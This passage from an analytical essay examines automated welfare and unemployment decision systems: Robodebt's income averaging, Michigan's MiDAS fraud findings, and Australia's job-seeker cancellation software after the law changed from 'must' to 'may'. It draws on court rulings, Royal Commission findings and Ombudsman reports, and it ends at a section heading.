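The false debt in the first row would not have arisen if the employer had reported the actual dates of the job. The software would then have divided 26,000 by 13 and assigned no income to the fortnights on benefit. But employers often reported the whole financial year as the period worked. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

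Answering the letter did not necessarily help. The person in the first row could log in, see the correct employer and annual total, and confirm both. The department did not warn them on the screen that it would use this answer to raise a debt.

### Why this was more than a data error

The system also made ordinary data errors. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and if an employer's name appeared in two forms, it could count the same earnings twice. Fixing these errors would not have prevented the 5,200-dollar debt, because that calculation uses only correct figures.

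Australia's Social Security Act bases benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so people can get support in fortnights when they earn little or nothing. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging income across fortnights could conflict with this rule. A February 2015 briefing to two ministers included the department's advice that the plan would need legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that income would be assessed the same way as before. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that one of them, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers while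 the Cabinet submission was being prepared.

An honest bill would have had to change, years afterwards, the basis on which people had received their benefits. The Royal Commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition in parliament and from the public. Parliament eventually passed an amendment that retrospectively validates "income apportionment", another method of spreading earnings over time, but expressly does not validate Robodebt's averaging (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025).

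The department's best defence was that it used averaging only as a last resort, after giving recipients, who knew more about their earnings than it did, a chance to explain. A 2017 in-house legal opinion took this view but cited no statute or court decision. But a recipient's silence doesn't show which fortnights they worked in. The letters used phrases such as "You need to tell us", but they were not formal demands under the legislation that allows the department to require information. The penalty was also flawed because it assumed that the person had broken a duty to report income, which an average can't prove.

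In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, rejected the department's position and advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had declared. Before Robodebt, officers had used averaging in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the average matched their real income.

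The advice led the government to settle *Amato*, a case that one recipient had brought in the Federal Court. When the case settled, the court declared that averaged income data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. A declaration made with a settlement contains less reasoning than a contested judgment would, but the government later conceded the point more broadly. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021) records the government's admission that it had no proper legal basis to raise, demand or recover debts based on averaging.

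Robodebt fits Citron's argument about hidden rulemaking better than her own example from Colorado does. The coded rule replaced the statutory one for hundreds of thousands of people without public debate. Senior officials had received written warnings that the two rules differed, so they could not blame a programmer's mistake.

### Why later review did not stop it

Someone with a Robodebt could ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that can set aside government decisions. They first had to work out what was wrong with the debt, and the notice did not explain the calculation. Some people managed this, and in a number of cases tribunal members cancelled the debts, ruling that averaging alone could not show what a person had earned.

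The Department of Human Services disagreed with these rulings but did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where it would have had to defend averaging in general. It followed the tribunal's directions in each case, for example by collecting other evidence of earnings, but kept averaging other recipients' income. The rulings were easier to ignore because the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, so other recipients could hardly find or cite them. The department's own reviewers did not always see the rulings either. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a significant 2017 tribunal ruling against the debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

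The department treated each tribunal loss as a problem with one person's evidence, so it gave up the benefit to later cases that Citron counts as a reason to correct a fault. It was not free to do this, because the law required the secretary of the Department of Social Services to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. The two departments had also agreed that rulings with significant legal errors should go to Social Services, which could then consider an appeal.

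The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, could have dealt with the general problem. During the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation, the Department of Social Services supplied its new legal opinion in favour of averaging but not its 2014 opinion against it. When the Ombudsman pressed for any older advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion but said that recipients had since gained a chance to correct the data. The Royal Commission found this untrue, because the original proposal had already included that chance. In the April 2017 report, the Ombudsman decided not to question the scheme's legal authority and concluded that the system raised accurate debts on the information available. The 5,200 dollars in the worked example would also be accurate by that standard, because the information available did not show when the person worked. Ministers and officials then relied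 on the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

The Department of Social Services received another warning in August 2018, when the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging of this kind. The department had requested the opinion after a tribunal member ruled against averaging, relying on an article by Professor Carney, a former member of the tribunal. Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it, and the scheme continued for another fifteen months.

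Two cases in the Federal Court forced a change. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging had no statutory basis. The Department of Human Services recalculated the applicant's debt as zero in the hope of ending the case, instead of defending the method and obtaining a ruling on it. It had done much the same after losing in the tribunal. But it also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, whose advice led to the settlement of the second case, *Amato*. On 19 November 2019, the minister for government services, Stuart Robert, announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely on tax office data. He said that the computer-driven method had affected only a "small cohort" (The New Daily, 2019).

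Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations address these failures, including publishing important first-tier decisions and bringing them to senior officials' attention. The Commission also recommended that a department that leaves legal advice in draft be required to record its reasons within three months. Another recommendation would generally stop the agency from recovering a debt while someone is disputing it, which would have helped people who knew how to dispute a debt but not those who had never received the letter.

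### The refunds and the Knox settlement

The "small cohort" was about 433,000 people. The Federal Court put the unlawful debts at 1.763 billion dollars or more, or roughly 4,070 dollars per person. The government had recovered about 751 million dollars from some 381,000 of these people. In May 2020, the Solicitor-General advised that the government would lose the part of a class action that sought repayment, and the government then announced refunds. According to the Royal Commission, it paid back 746 million dollars and wrote off 1.751 billion dollars in debts. The second figure must include the refunded debts, since it nearly equals the total of all the unlawful debts.

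The refunds returned the money but did not compensate anyone for the harm. The class action had begun on the day of Robert's announcement. The parties settled it for $112 million, and the court approved the settlement in 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the sum as interest for certain group members plus legal costs. The Royal Commission then published many thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not had when they settled. In September 2024, two members of the original class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied for permission to appeal against the settlement.

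The documents supported a claim of misfeasance in public office. To win, a person has to show that an official acted unlawfully and either knew this or was recklessly indifferent to it. The official must also have intended the harm, known that it was likely, or consciously disregarded the risk. No court decided whether the officials behind Robodebt had done this, because the government agreed to a new settlement in 2025. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, approved it on 23 June 2026. In addition to the earlier 112 million dollars, the government will pay up to 548.5 million: 475 million for compensation, 13.5 million for legal costs and up to 60 million for administration.

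People who repaid more than they owed can take a fixed payment of 1,750 dollars without proving any loss. Those who repaid nothing, or no more than their recalculated debt, can get 1,000 dollars if they show that the false debt harmed them. Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment, which takes longer but can lead to a payment of up to 50,000 dollars for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a death that a Robodebt had materially contributed to. It excludes people whose debts were based on information they gave in reply to the department's letter, since the department did not average their income.

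The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered for compensation and that the programme cost the government more than 2.4 billion dollars. Fewer than a third as many people registered as had received unlawful debts, and compensation, like a tribunal review, reached only those who came forward.

The compensation payments needed their own law because, under the ordinary rules, they could have counted as income and reduced recipients' benefits. The government could also have recovered part of the money under its general compensation rules. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that parliament passed the bill on 17 September and that it received royal assent the next day. The Act exempts the payments from both sets of rules. An income tax exemption is to follow by the middle of 2027, according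 to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. In October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* said that fixed payments would run from that month until March 2027 and that individual payments would start in mid-2028. Recipients do not have to report the compensation as income, but they still have to report changes in their bank balances.

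### Would a human check have prevented it?

Having staff handle Robodebt cases did not change the rule for raising debts. In 2015, before the online system opened, the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases. If a recipient did not respond, the department still relied on the tax office's figure to raise a debt. Services Australia, the department's successor, counts this "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" among the versions of Robodebt. There are no separate error figures for the manual version, so nobody can say whether staff caught some false debts. It is therefore only a partial test of the common lesson that a person should have checked each debt before the department raised it.

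A reviewer told to apply averaging would have confirmed the debt in the worked example. Her file would show earnings of 26,000 dollars for the financial year and no reply from the recipient. She could check the division of 26,000 by 26 and the benefit formula, then approve a debt of 5,200 dollars without making a mistake. A reviewer who could telephone the employer would learn when the job had ended and find that there was no debt. Both would be reviewing an individual case, but only the second could find out what the person earned in each fortnight and act on it.

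The first reviewer would still have been useful. She might have noticed that the system had counted one employer twice, or that income the person had already declared was missing. The department should have had a check of this kind, which would have removed some debts caused by bad data, though not those that came from averaging alone.

Restoring the old inquiry would have worked much better, but it would also have ended the scheme as planned. The government proposed to examine 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken about 43 years at the former rate of 20,000 files a year. The online system sent out 20,000 letters a week. To restore the inquiry, the department would have had to hire many more officers or pursue far fewer people, and the projected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Pursuing fewer people might have lost little money, because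 the Royal Commission thought that the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the overpayments by value. The department eventually needed large numbers of temporary staff anyway to answer enquiries about the failing online system.

Reviewers who disagreed with averaging might also have protested, but at least one staff member did so without success. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts how Colleen Taylor wrote to the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, in February 2017 to warn of "a very dramatic change" in how compliance staff assessed income. A protest from thousands of reviewers might have been harder to dismiss, but the department also limited the effect of rulings by tribunal members, who had independence and legal authority.

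The end of the scheme is also weak evidence for human checking. When the department announced in November 2019 that staff would take over from computer-driven averaging, it also stopped relying on tax data alone. Staff would still have raised false debts if they had kept averaging, and software that required evidence for each fortnight would have avoided them.

The programmers could have made "no debt" the default and had the program close the case, or pass it to an officer, whenever it lacked fortnightly figures. This choice resembles the one about the blank "unreasonable" field in the savings rule. Under a default of "no debt", some people would have kept money they were not entitled to, including the person in the second row of the table if no officer followed up the case. The losses from missing figures would have fallen on the government instead of on people who owed nothing.

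The Royal Commission recommended a clear route to review, a plain explanation that the agency uses automated decisions, and access to the business rules and algorithms for independent experts. It did not recommend that a person decide every case, but staff would have to consider each person's circumstances before starting to recover a debt. Publishing the rules would have been particularly useful here, because an expert could have compared averaging with the Social Security Act and found the conflict without opening anyone's file.

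## Michigan: unemployment fraud findings and penalties issued by software

Michigan's unemployment software averaged wages much as Robodebt did, but it also issued findings that claimants had lied. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find overpayments, accuse people of intentional fraud and collect penalties of up to four times the benefits in question. The agency was short of money after the recession. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 and that the state's Auditor General found it had collected no fraud penalties for more than three years.

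### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

Five claimants later sued the officials and contractors responsible, so court records describe the procedure in detail. The main account is a December 2020 opinion by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*.

A case began when a former employer objected to a claim, for example by reporting that the person had resigned, or when MiDAS found that wage and benefit records disagreed. The agency had wage totals for each quarter, and MiDAS divided them evenly among the quarter's 13 weeks. In her dissent from Sutton's 2023 opinion in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, Judge Alice Batchelder gives the example of a woman who receives benefits in January and earns $1,300 from a new job in March. MiDAS assigns $100 to every week of the quarter, so she appears to have concealed earnings while receiving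 benefits. One real claimant, Khadija Cole, received a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks.

MiDAS then issued a questionnaire. Claimants who had agreed to electronic correspondence received it in their online account, along with an email asking them to check the account, with no reason given. MiDAS searched records going back six years, so many of these people had long since stopped claiming benefits. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013, and her questionnaire appeared in May 2014. She later admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits. Paper questionnaires went to the last address in the database, and the post office returned thousands of the agency's letters as undeliverable.

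Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. If no reply arrived in time, MiDAS recorded a finding that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. A US Department of Labor investigation, which Batchelder cites, traced most of the automated fraud findings to missing replies.

The agency then sent two notices with the same title and form number, one about the overpayment and one about the fraud, along with a list of the sums due. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. The notices gave a telephone number for questions, but the Auditor General found that the agency left more than 90 percent of calls to it unanswered. Claimants who appealed came to the hearing without knowing the agency's evidence, because they had no access to MiDAS and there were no paper copies.

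Penalties ranged from two to four times the overpayment, plus interest of 1 percent a month, compounded daily. In Batchelder's example, the woman received $400 in January and MiDAS made its finding four years later. She would owe the $400, a $1,600 penalty and interest on both, for a total of $3,232 (2,000 × 1.616). Cahoo's bill was $7,095 in benefits plus a $28,380 penalty.

If nobody appealed, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then had the federal and state tax authorities hand over the person's refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages. Kristen Mendyk, whose questionnaire and notices had gone to a former address, lost $5,983.71 in this way between 2014 and 2016.

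### What the program used in place of intent

A mismatch in the records may show that someone was overpaid, but it can't show that the person lied. People can enter the same wrong figure through carelessness, misunderstanding the form or cheating. Mendyk, for instance, accepted that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake.

Some mismatches arose even when the claimant reported the correct total. Northern Express, a Michigan newspaper, describes a claimant named Martin whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while the employer reported what she had earned in each week. To use invented figures, if she earned $150 one week and $300 the next, she would report $225 for both, and neither week would match the employer's record. MiDAS issued a fraud finding against Martin, and she needed a year and a half to clear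 herself.

A person investigating such a case would ask for an explanation and judge whether it was believable. MiDAS had no programming for this. It instead applied "logic trees", fixed sequences of conditions that led from the claimant's replies to a finding. The questionnaire asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, but the program ignored the answer "no". It used a second question, about why the claimant had believed they were entitled to benefits, which offered eight answers:

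| Reply to the second question | Finding by MiDAS |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money" | Intentional fraud |
| Someone else had filed the claim or reported for me | Intentional fraud |
| I had not yet been paid, reported net instead of gross pay, misunderstood the reporting, or thought my employer reported for me | Overpayment by mistake |
| "Other" | No automatic finding |
| No reply by the deadline | Intentional fraud |

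Nearly anyone who had lost a job, including someone fully entitled to the money, could truthfully say that they needed it. The list included no option for people who believed they had met the conditions. The form had some space for an explanation, but the program did not use what people wrote there unless they had chosen "Other".

The rule about missing replies did the most damage. As with the blank `unreasonable` field in the savings rule, someone had to choose a default, and the agency chose to find the claimant guilty. Robodebt treated a missing reply as a reason to assume steady earnings. MiDAS also treated it as proof of intent to defraud, although some claimants hadn't replied because they had never seen the questionnaire.

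Claimants who did open the questionnaire also couldn't easily tell what was at stake. It was headed as a request for information about "possible ineligibility or disqualification" and gave no reason for the agency's suspicion. Unlike the agency's previous form, it didn't warn that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding. In a March 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the form gave claimants almost no notice of what they had supposedly done.

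CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm involved in the project, had advised the agency to make the questionnaire clearer and to have the software recommend decisions to an examiner. This would have made MiDAS a decision-support system, though one that favored the software's recommendation, because an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to reject it. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty was too harsh. That reluctance had informally protected claimants, much like the leniency that Hartzog and colleagues describe among police officers. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his superiors had not acted on his advice.

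### Comparing the two reversal rates

After the agency switched off automated fraud findings in August 2015, it re-examined old cases. Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93 percent among 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* puts the number of false findings at 20,965. The agency then reviewed cases in which its staff had also played some part. It published an interim count in May 2017 (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017) and final figures in August (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

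| Results published | Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 (interim) | Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 (final) | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 (final) | Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93 percent reversal rate is therefore accurate for the first batch, but 85 percent is the better figure for automated findings as a whole. If the 40,195 cases include the whole first batch, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the others. The 44 percent rate applies to 22,589 cases, not to the roughly 31,000 that remained after the first batch. The agency overturned a total of 43,928 findings, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

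In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that the claimant had received too much but had not intended to commit fraud. So the reversal rates measure false accusations of fraud, and the share of claimants who owed nothing must have been lower.

The error rate was 85 percent for automated findings and 44 percent for cases involving staff, but human involvement may not explain the difference. The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, and the groups differed in other ways. The staff cases had also involved contact with the claimant, as the agency noted in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), whereas most automated findings followed a missing reply. Even a program might have made fewer mistakes if it had used the claimant's explanation. The questionnaire also affected which cases were automated, since the answer "Other" took a case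 out of the automated process.

Staff sometimes did very little in cases counted as having "staff involvement." In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed his old handwritten answers into MiDAS and opened the file, and the software closed it about four hours later. In Mendyk's case, the agency's witness thought an examiner had made the findings, but the record showed that the software changed the status within seconds, late in the evening. The agency's categories also changed during the review. The group with staff involvement shrank from about 28,000 cases in May to 22,589 in August, although the total number of cases grew from about 50,000 to 62,784.

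When staff made the decisions, they often applied the same rule that was coded into the software. In 72 percent of the reversals counted by May 2017, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. If the agency had upheld all of these findings, its reversal rate would have been about 13 percent instead of 47.5 percent. Staff handling failed in a different way in the case of Michelle Davison, whose file lists employees' names beside nearly every step. The post office returned a notice, and she later telephoned with a new address, but nobody sent her the questionnaire again. The agency found her guilty of fraud two weeks after that call, and she won a late appeal in 2017.

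The reversal rates also depend on who did the review and what information they had. The agency reviewed its own work, sometimes with information that arrived after the original decision. It reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often failed to do, so some people who had cheated probably benefited. The review left out another 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. An experiment that gave similar cases to people and to software would show the effect of human review more clearly, but even without one, a reversal rate of 44 percent among cases referred to an investigator is very high.

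### The constitutional test for a hearing

The US Constitution forbids a state to take someone's property without due process of law. Courts decide how much procedure this requires by weighing three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge*:

- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it wrongly, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
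- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The private interest was large. Batchelder cites the Department of Labor's finding that most of the recovery actions were for more than $10,000, and the people affected had recently been out of work. The Supreme Court had held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments. The reversal rates suggest that the risk of error was also unusually high. Michigan had a real interest in recovering overpayments, but the US District Court saw little or no benefit to the state in hiding the grounds for its suspicion, and thought that adding them to a form would be a small burden.

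As a rough calculation, suppose that a phone call to the claimant costs $50 and reduces the risk of a false fraud finding by only five percentage points. If a false finding costs the claimant $10,000, the call prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × $10,000, or $500. The $50 and the five percentage points are invented, but with penalties this large, the call would be worth its cost even if it were much less effective than one would hope.

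Having an expert examine the logic trees is harder to justify in a single case, unless the court also counts the later cases that a correction would benefit, as Citron proposes. She contrasts faulty software with *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), in which nine students wanted full hearings before their schools suspended them. Nine hearings would have been cheap, but the Supreme Court also considered the expense of holding one for every student suspended in the future, and refused to require them. By contrast, if rewriting MiDAS's questionnaire and its rule on missing replies had cost $100,000, that would have been about $2.50 for each of the 40,195 automated findings. This argument supports repairing the program more strongly than having a person check every case, because each check adds the cost of an examiner's time.

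Clay (2019), in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, held that later remedies, such as compensation, are not enough when people lose property through an established state procedure. In *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), the Supreme Court had accepted a later remedy for a prisoner whose mail-order goods the guards had negligently lost, because a state can't hold a hearing before an accident it can't foresee. Citron argues that agencies can foresee programming mistakes. The case against Michigan was stronger still, because its rule on missing replies was not a mistake in the code.

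Citron also points out that agencies may correct an algorithm that misses wrongdoers but not one that flags innocent people. Michigan had a financial reason to leave false fraud findings uncorrected. According to Batchelder, the agency's operating fund grew by $152 million while the agency used MiDAS, although this sum does not separate valid penalties from false ones.

### Cahoo, Bauserman and the changes in Michigan

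Cahoo and four other claimants sued contractors and agency staff in federal court in March 2017. Clay's 2019 ruling let their due process claim proceed on the assumption that their allegations were true. But in December 2020, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (Lawson, 2020) barred them from representing everyone MiDAS had accused, partly because the outcome would depend on whether each person had actually received notice. The court therefore had to assess MiDAS from a few people's cases, although the program had made tens of thousands of findings. It dismissed Pak's claim in 2021.

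On 15 June 2023, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the last two agency officials in the case, Geskey and the former director Sharon Moffett-Massey, were immune. American officials do not have to pay damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. The judges disagreed about when the four remaining claimants had lost their property. Sutton, writing for the majority, concluded that they lost it when the agency seized their wages or refunds or refused them new benefits, months or years after the finding. On this view, the notices and the 30-day appeal period came before the loss, and no earlier case clearly showed that they were inadequate. Batchelder concluded that the claimants lost their property at the finding itself, which disqualified them and imposed the penalty, so an appeal came too late to prevent the loss.

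Sutton gives weight to an appeal that the claimants say they did not know they could make. But the ruling is narrow. The majority did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional, and it set aside the delivery problems because nobody had presented evidence linking them to these two officials. It also agreed that it "does not make sense" to let a program make findings that require judging intent. Claims against CSG and FAST Enterprises, which configured MiDAS, were still pending.

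The other main lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, was filed on 9 September 2015 (Michigan Supreme Court, 2021) and ended in a payment. The Michigan Supreme Court had revived the suit by ruling that the claimants had filed in time, according to Gongwer, a political news service. Gongwer also reported that the state had never explained whether MiDAS had malfunctioned or had worked as designed. The evidence in *Cahoo* points mainly to the design, since an agency witness testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees.

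Another dispute was whether people could claim damages from the state for violating its constitution. Gadola (2019), in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, followed precedent but urged the Michigan Supreme Court to reconsider it. In late January 2024, the Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. Carr explains that the money was for wider harm, such as lost homes and bankruptcies, and came on top of earlier refunds. In August 2017, the agency had said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

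The main legal change came in January 2017, when Governor Rick Snyder signed a law against fraud findings without human verification, according to the Associated Press. That week, in an earlier lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal judge also stopped the agency from collecting on the old findings until staff had reviewed them individually and sent new notices. The agency settled the lawsuit soon afterwards. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), it agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, to delay collection during an appeal, and to obtain wage records showing what people earned in a particular week. For cases that staff had already handled, the requirement for weekly records probably mattered more than the new law, because examiners had relied on averages.

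The agency could not lower the fourfold penalty itself because state law set it. Wanda Stokes, director of the agency's parent department, planned to ask legislators for a more reasonable one, the Associated Press reported later that month. The state also hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement for MiDAS, which the agency planned to have running by 2025.

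## Australian job-seeker penalties: the law gained a discretion and the software did not

Michigan planned to replace its software after passing its new law on human verification. In April 2022, Australia's parliament changed the law on job-seeker penalties so that officials could choose whether to cancel someone's payment. The government did not change the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically for more than two years. An official looked into each case first, so the system did have prior human review, but the official never considered whether to cancel the payment.

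### Demerits, zones and penalties

People on unemployment payments in Australia have to meet what the government calls mutual obligations, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since July 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the consequences for failing to meet them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia, which pays the benefits, decides on financial penalties. Contracted companies and charities, known as employment services providers, set most people's obligations and make the earlier decisions. The agencies run the framework on a large, mostly automated IT system.

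The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how a person moves through three zones:

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Green Zone | A failure without a valid reason brings a demerit and moves the person to the Warning Zone | Provider |
| Warning Zone, third demerit | An interview about whether the tasks suit the person | Provider |
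| Warning Zone, fifth demerit | A second assessment; people found capable enter the Penalty Zone, and the others return to the Green Zone | Services Australia |
| Penalty Zone, first failure without a reasonable excuse | Loss of one week's payment | Services Australia |
| Penalty Zone, second such failure | Loss of two weeks' payment | Services Australia |
| Penalty Zone, third such failure | Cancellation; the person has to reapply and goes four weeks without payment | Services Australia |

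A person leaves the Warning Zone after meeting every requirement for six months, and the Penalty Zone after three. Missing a job interview can bring the next assessment forward. Someone who refuses a suitable job can lose four weeks' payment, even without a demerit.

On the ordinary route, then, cancellation comes after eight recorded failures and two checks of whether the person can manage the tasks. The framework's stated aim was to punish only people who persistently ignore their obligations, but many of those whose payments were cancelled had serious difficulties. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 24 percent of the people whose payments the agencies cancelled unlawfully had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or very poor literacy. First Nations people made up 46 percent of the group,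 compared with 16 percent of those using the provider-run employment service.

JobSeeker Payment rates started at $715.10 a fortnight in 2025, so a person who went four weeks without it lost at least $1,430, which is a large amount for someone with little money.

### From "must" to "may"

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 governs penalties for persistent failures. The amendment left its two conditions alone and changed what follows from them:

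| | Before 8 April 2022 | From 8 April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | The Secretary is satisfied that the person has persistently failed to meet obligations | The same |
| Second condition | The person does not satisfy the Secretary that there was a reasonable excuse | The same |
| Result | "the Secretary must, in accordance with that instrument, determine" that the payment is cancelled | "the Secretary may determine" that the payment is cancelled |

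The Secretary heads the employment department, and officers at Services Australia make these decisions under delegated powers. The "instrument" is a set of detailed rules on what counts as persistent failure.

The software was a correct translation of the old section. It became wrong on 8 April 2022 without anyone having touched it:

```
old law, and the software before and after the change:
    if persistent failure and no reasonable excuse:
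        cancel payment

new law:
    if persistent failure and no reasonable excuse:
        an official decides whether to cancel payment
```

Suppose a man in the Penalty Zone sleeps through a nine o'clock appointment and turns up at three. This is his third failure in the zone, and oversleeping is not a reasonable excuse. The officer had to cancel his payment under the old section, but under the new one she had to consider his circumstances and could decide that losing four weeks' money was too harsh for arriving six hours late. The government gave a similar example when it proposed the change. Its explanatory memorandum to parliament said that officials could spare people a penalty that "will have no practical effect or is otherwise not the appropriate response".

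The discretion could also have helped people who had an excuse but couldn't explain or prove it. The second condition requires the job seeker to satisfy the officer, so someone who can't explain what happened, or can't provide evidence of it, doesn't meet it. After April 2022, an officer who suspected that illness or homelessness had caused the failure could still have decided against cancellation.

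In practice, officers went on asking only whether the job seeker had an excuse. If they found none, they recorded the failure in the system, which cancelled the payment at once. The Ombudsman found that the software gave officers no opportunity to exercise the discretion, and that officers did not consider it themselves. Fixing this required both changing the software and telling officers that the law now gave them a choice.

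The agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations in this way, affecting 964 people, before the Secretary stopped them on 4 July 2024. That was only eight or nine a week, and an officer already had each file open, so considering whether to use the discretion would have taken a few more minutes per case.

The 985 decisions were unlawful because nobody exercised the discretion. An officer who had exercised it might still have cancelled some of the 964 people's payments, but nobody can know how many, since no officer made that judgement at the time.

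### A computer's decision as the Secretary's decision

Section 6A of the same Act lets the Secretary arrange for computer programs to make decisions under social security law. It treats these as the Secretary's own decisions, and lawyers call them deemed decisions.

Provisions like this are common in Australian statutes. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), which drafts federal bills, says in its guidance that the person named is usually the minister, the head of the agency or the agency itself, depending on who holds the power and the responsibility under the rest of the law. The Office also expects such provisions to come with safeguards and transparency requirements.

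If a statute says "the Secretary may determine" and a program produces the result, a lawyer could question whether there has been a decision. Section 6A settles that question and makes a known official responsible. This was useful in 2024, because that official could halt every cancellation under section 42AF(2) with one instruction.

The agencies could have tried to defend the cancellations under section 6A by arguing that if a program can make the Secretary's decisions, it can also exercise the Secretary's discretion. But according to the Ombudsman's own guide to automated decisions, quoted in the August 2025 report, courts have not said clearly whether an official must exercise every discretion personally. The guide advises agencies not to automate any discretion until they have independent legal advice.

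These decisions would have been invalid even if the law allowed a program to exercise the discretion. To exercise it, the program would have needed at least one condition that distinguished people who should lose their payments from people who should not. It had none, so it applied "may" as if it were still "must". Section 6A could attribute the cancellation to the Secretary, but neither the program nor the officer had weighed whether to cancel the payment, as the new wording required.

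### Why nobody changed the software

The agencies told the Ombudsman that they had never meant to change how they worked. The employment department said the amendment was supposed "to better reflect existing practice and procedures". Staff sometimes cancelled a payment and restored it soon afterwards, once they had accepted the job seeker's excuse, and the amendment was meant to support this. But it also made another part of their existing practice unlawful.

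Services Australia came close to finding the problem a year before the law took effect. In April 2021, the employment department sent it a draft of the bill and explained that the change from "must" to "may" would add flexibility and that no process needed to change for now. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". After the agencies met on 27 April, the employment department wrote that Services Australia had identified no effects on its work and that they could revisit the matter if any appeared. Services Australia raised no further concerns and could not give the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached this view. The government introduced the bill on 27 May.

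The employment department's policy team assumed that the lawyers knew the process was automated. The lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant, and later said that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". Both teams may have acted in good faith, and nothing in the Ombudsman's account suggests that anyone knew in April 2022 that the cancellations were unlawful. In Robodebt, by contrast, senior officials had received written warnings.

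The agencies' explanation has some merit, because the government did tell parliament in the explanatory memorandum that it expected no changes to processes. But the same memorandum described a broad power to spare people a penalty, and parliament enacted the word "may", with no limits on what an official could take into account. The intention to keep the process unchanged could not remove that power from the Act. The Ombudsman also acknowledges that the change was a small part of a large bill that officials were preparing quickly, but says the speed was a reason to pay more attention to Services Australia's question.

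The agencies did update the instrument mentioned in section 42AF(2). They changed no other policy, procedure or part of the system.

### Tests that could not find the error

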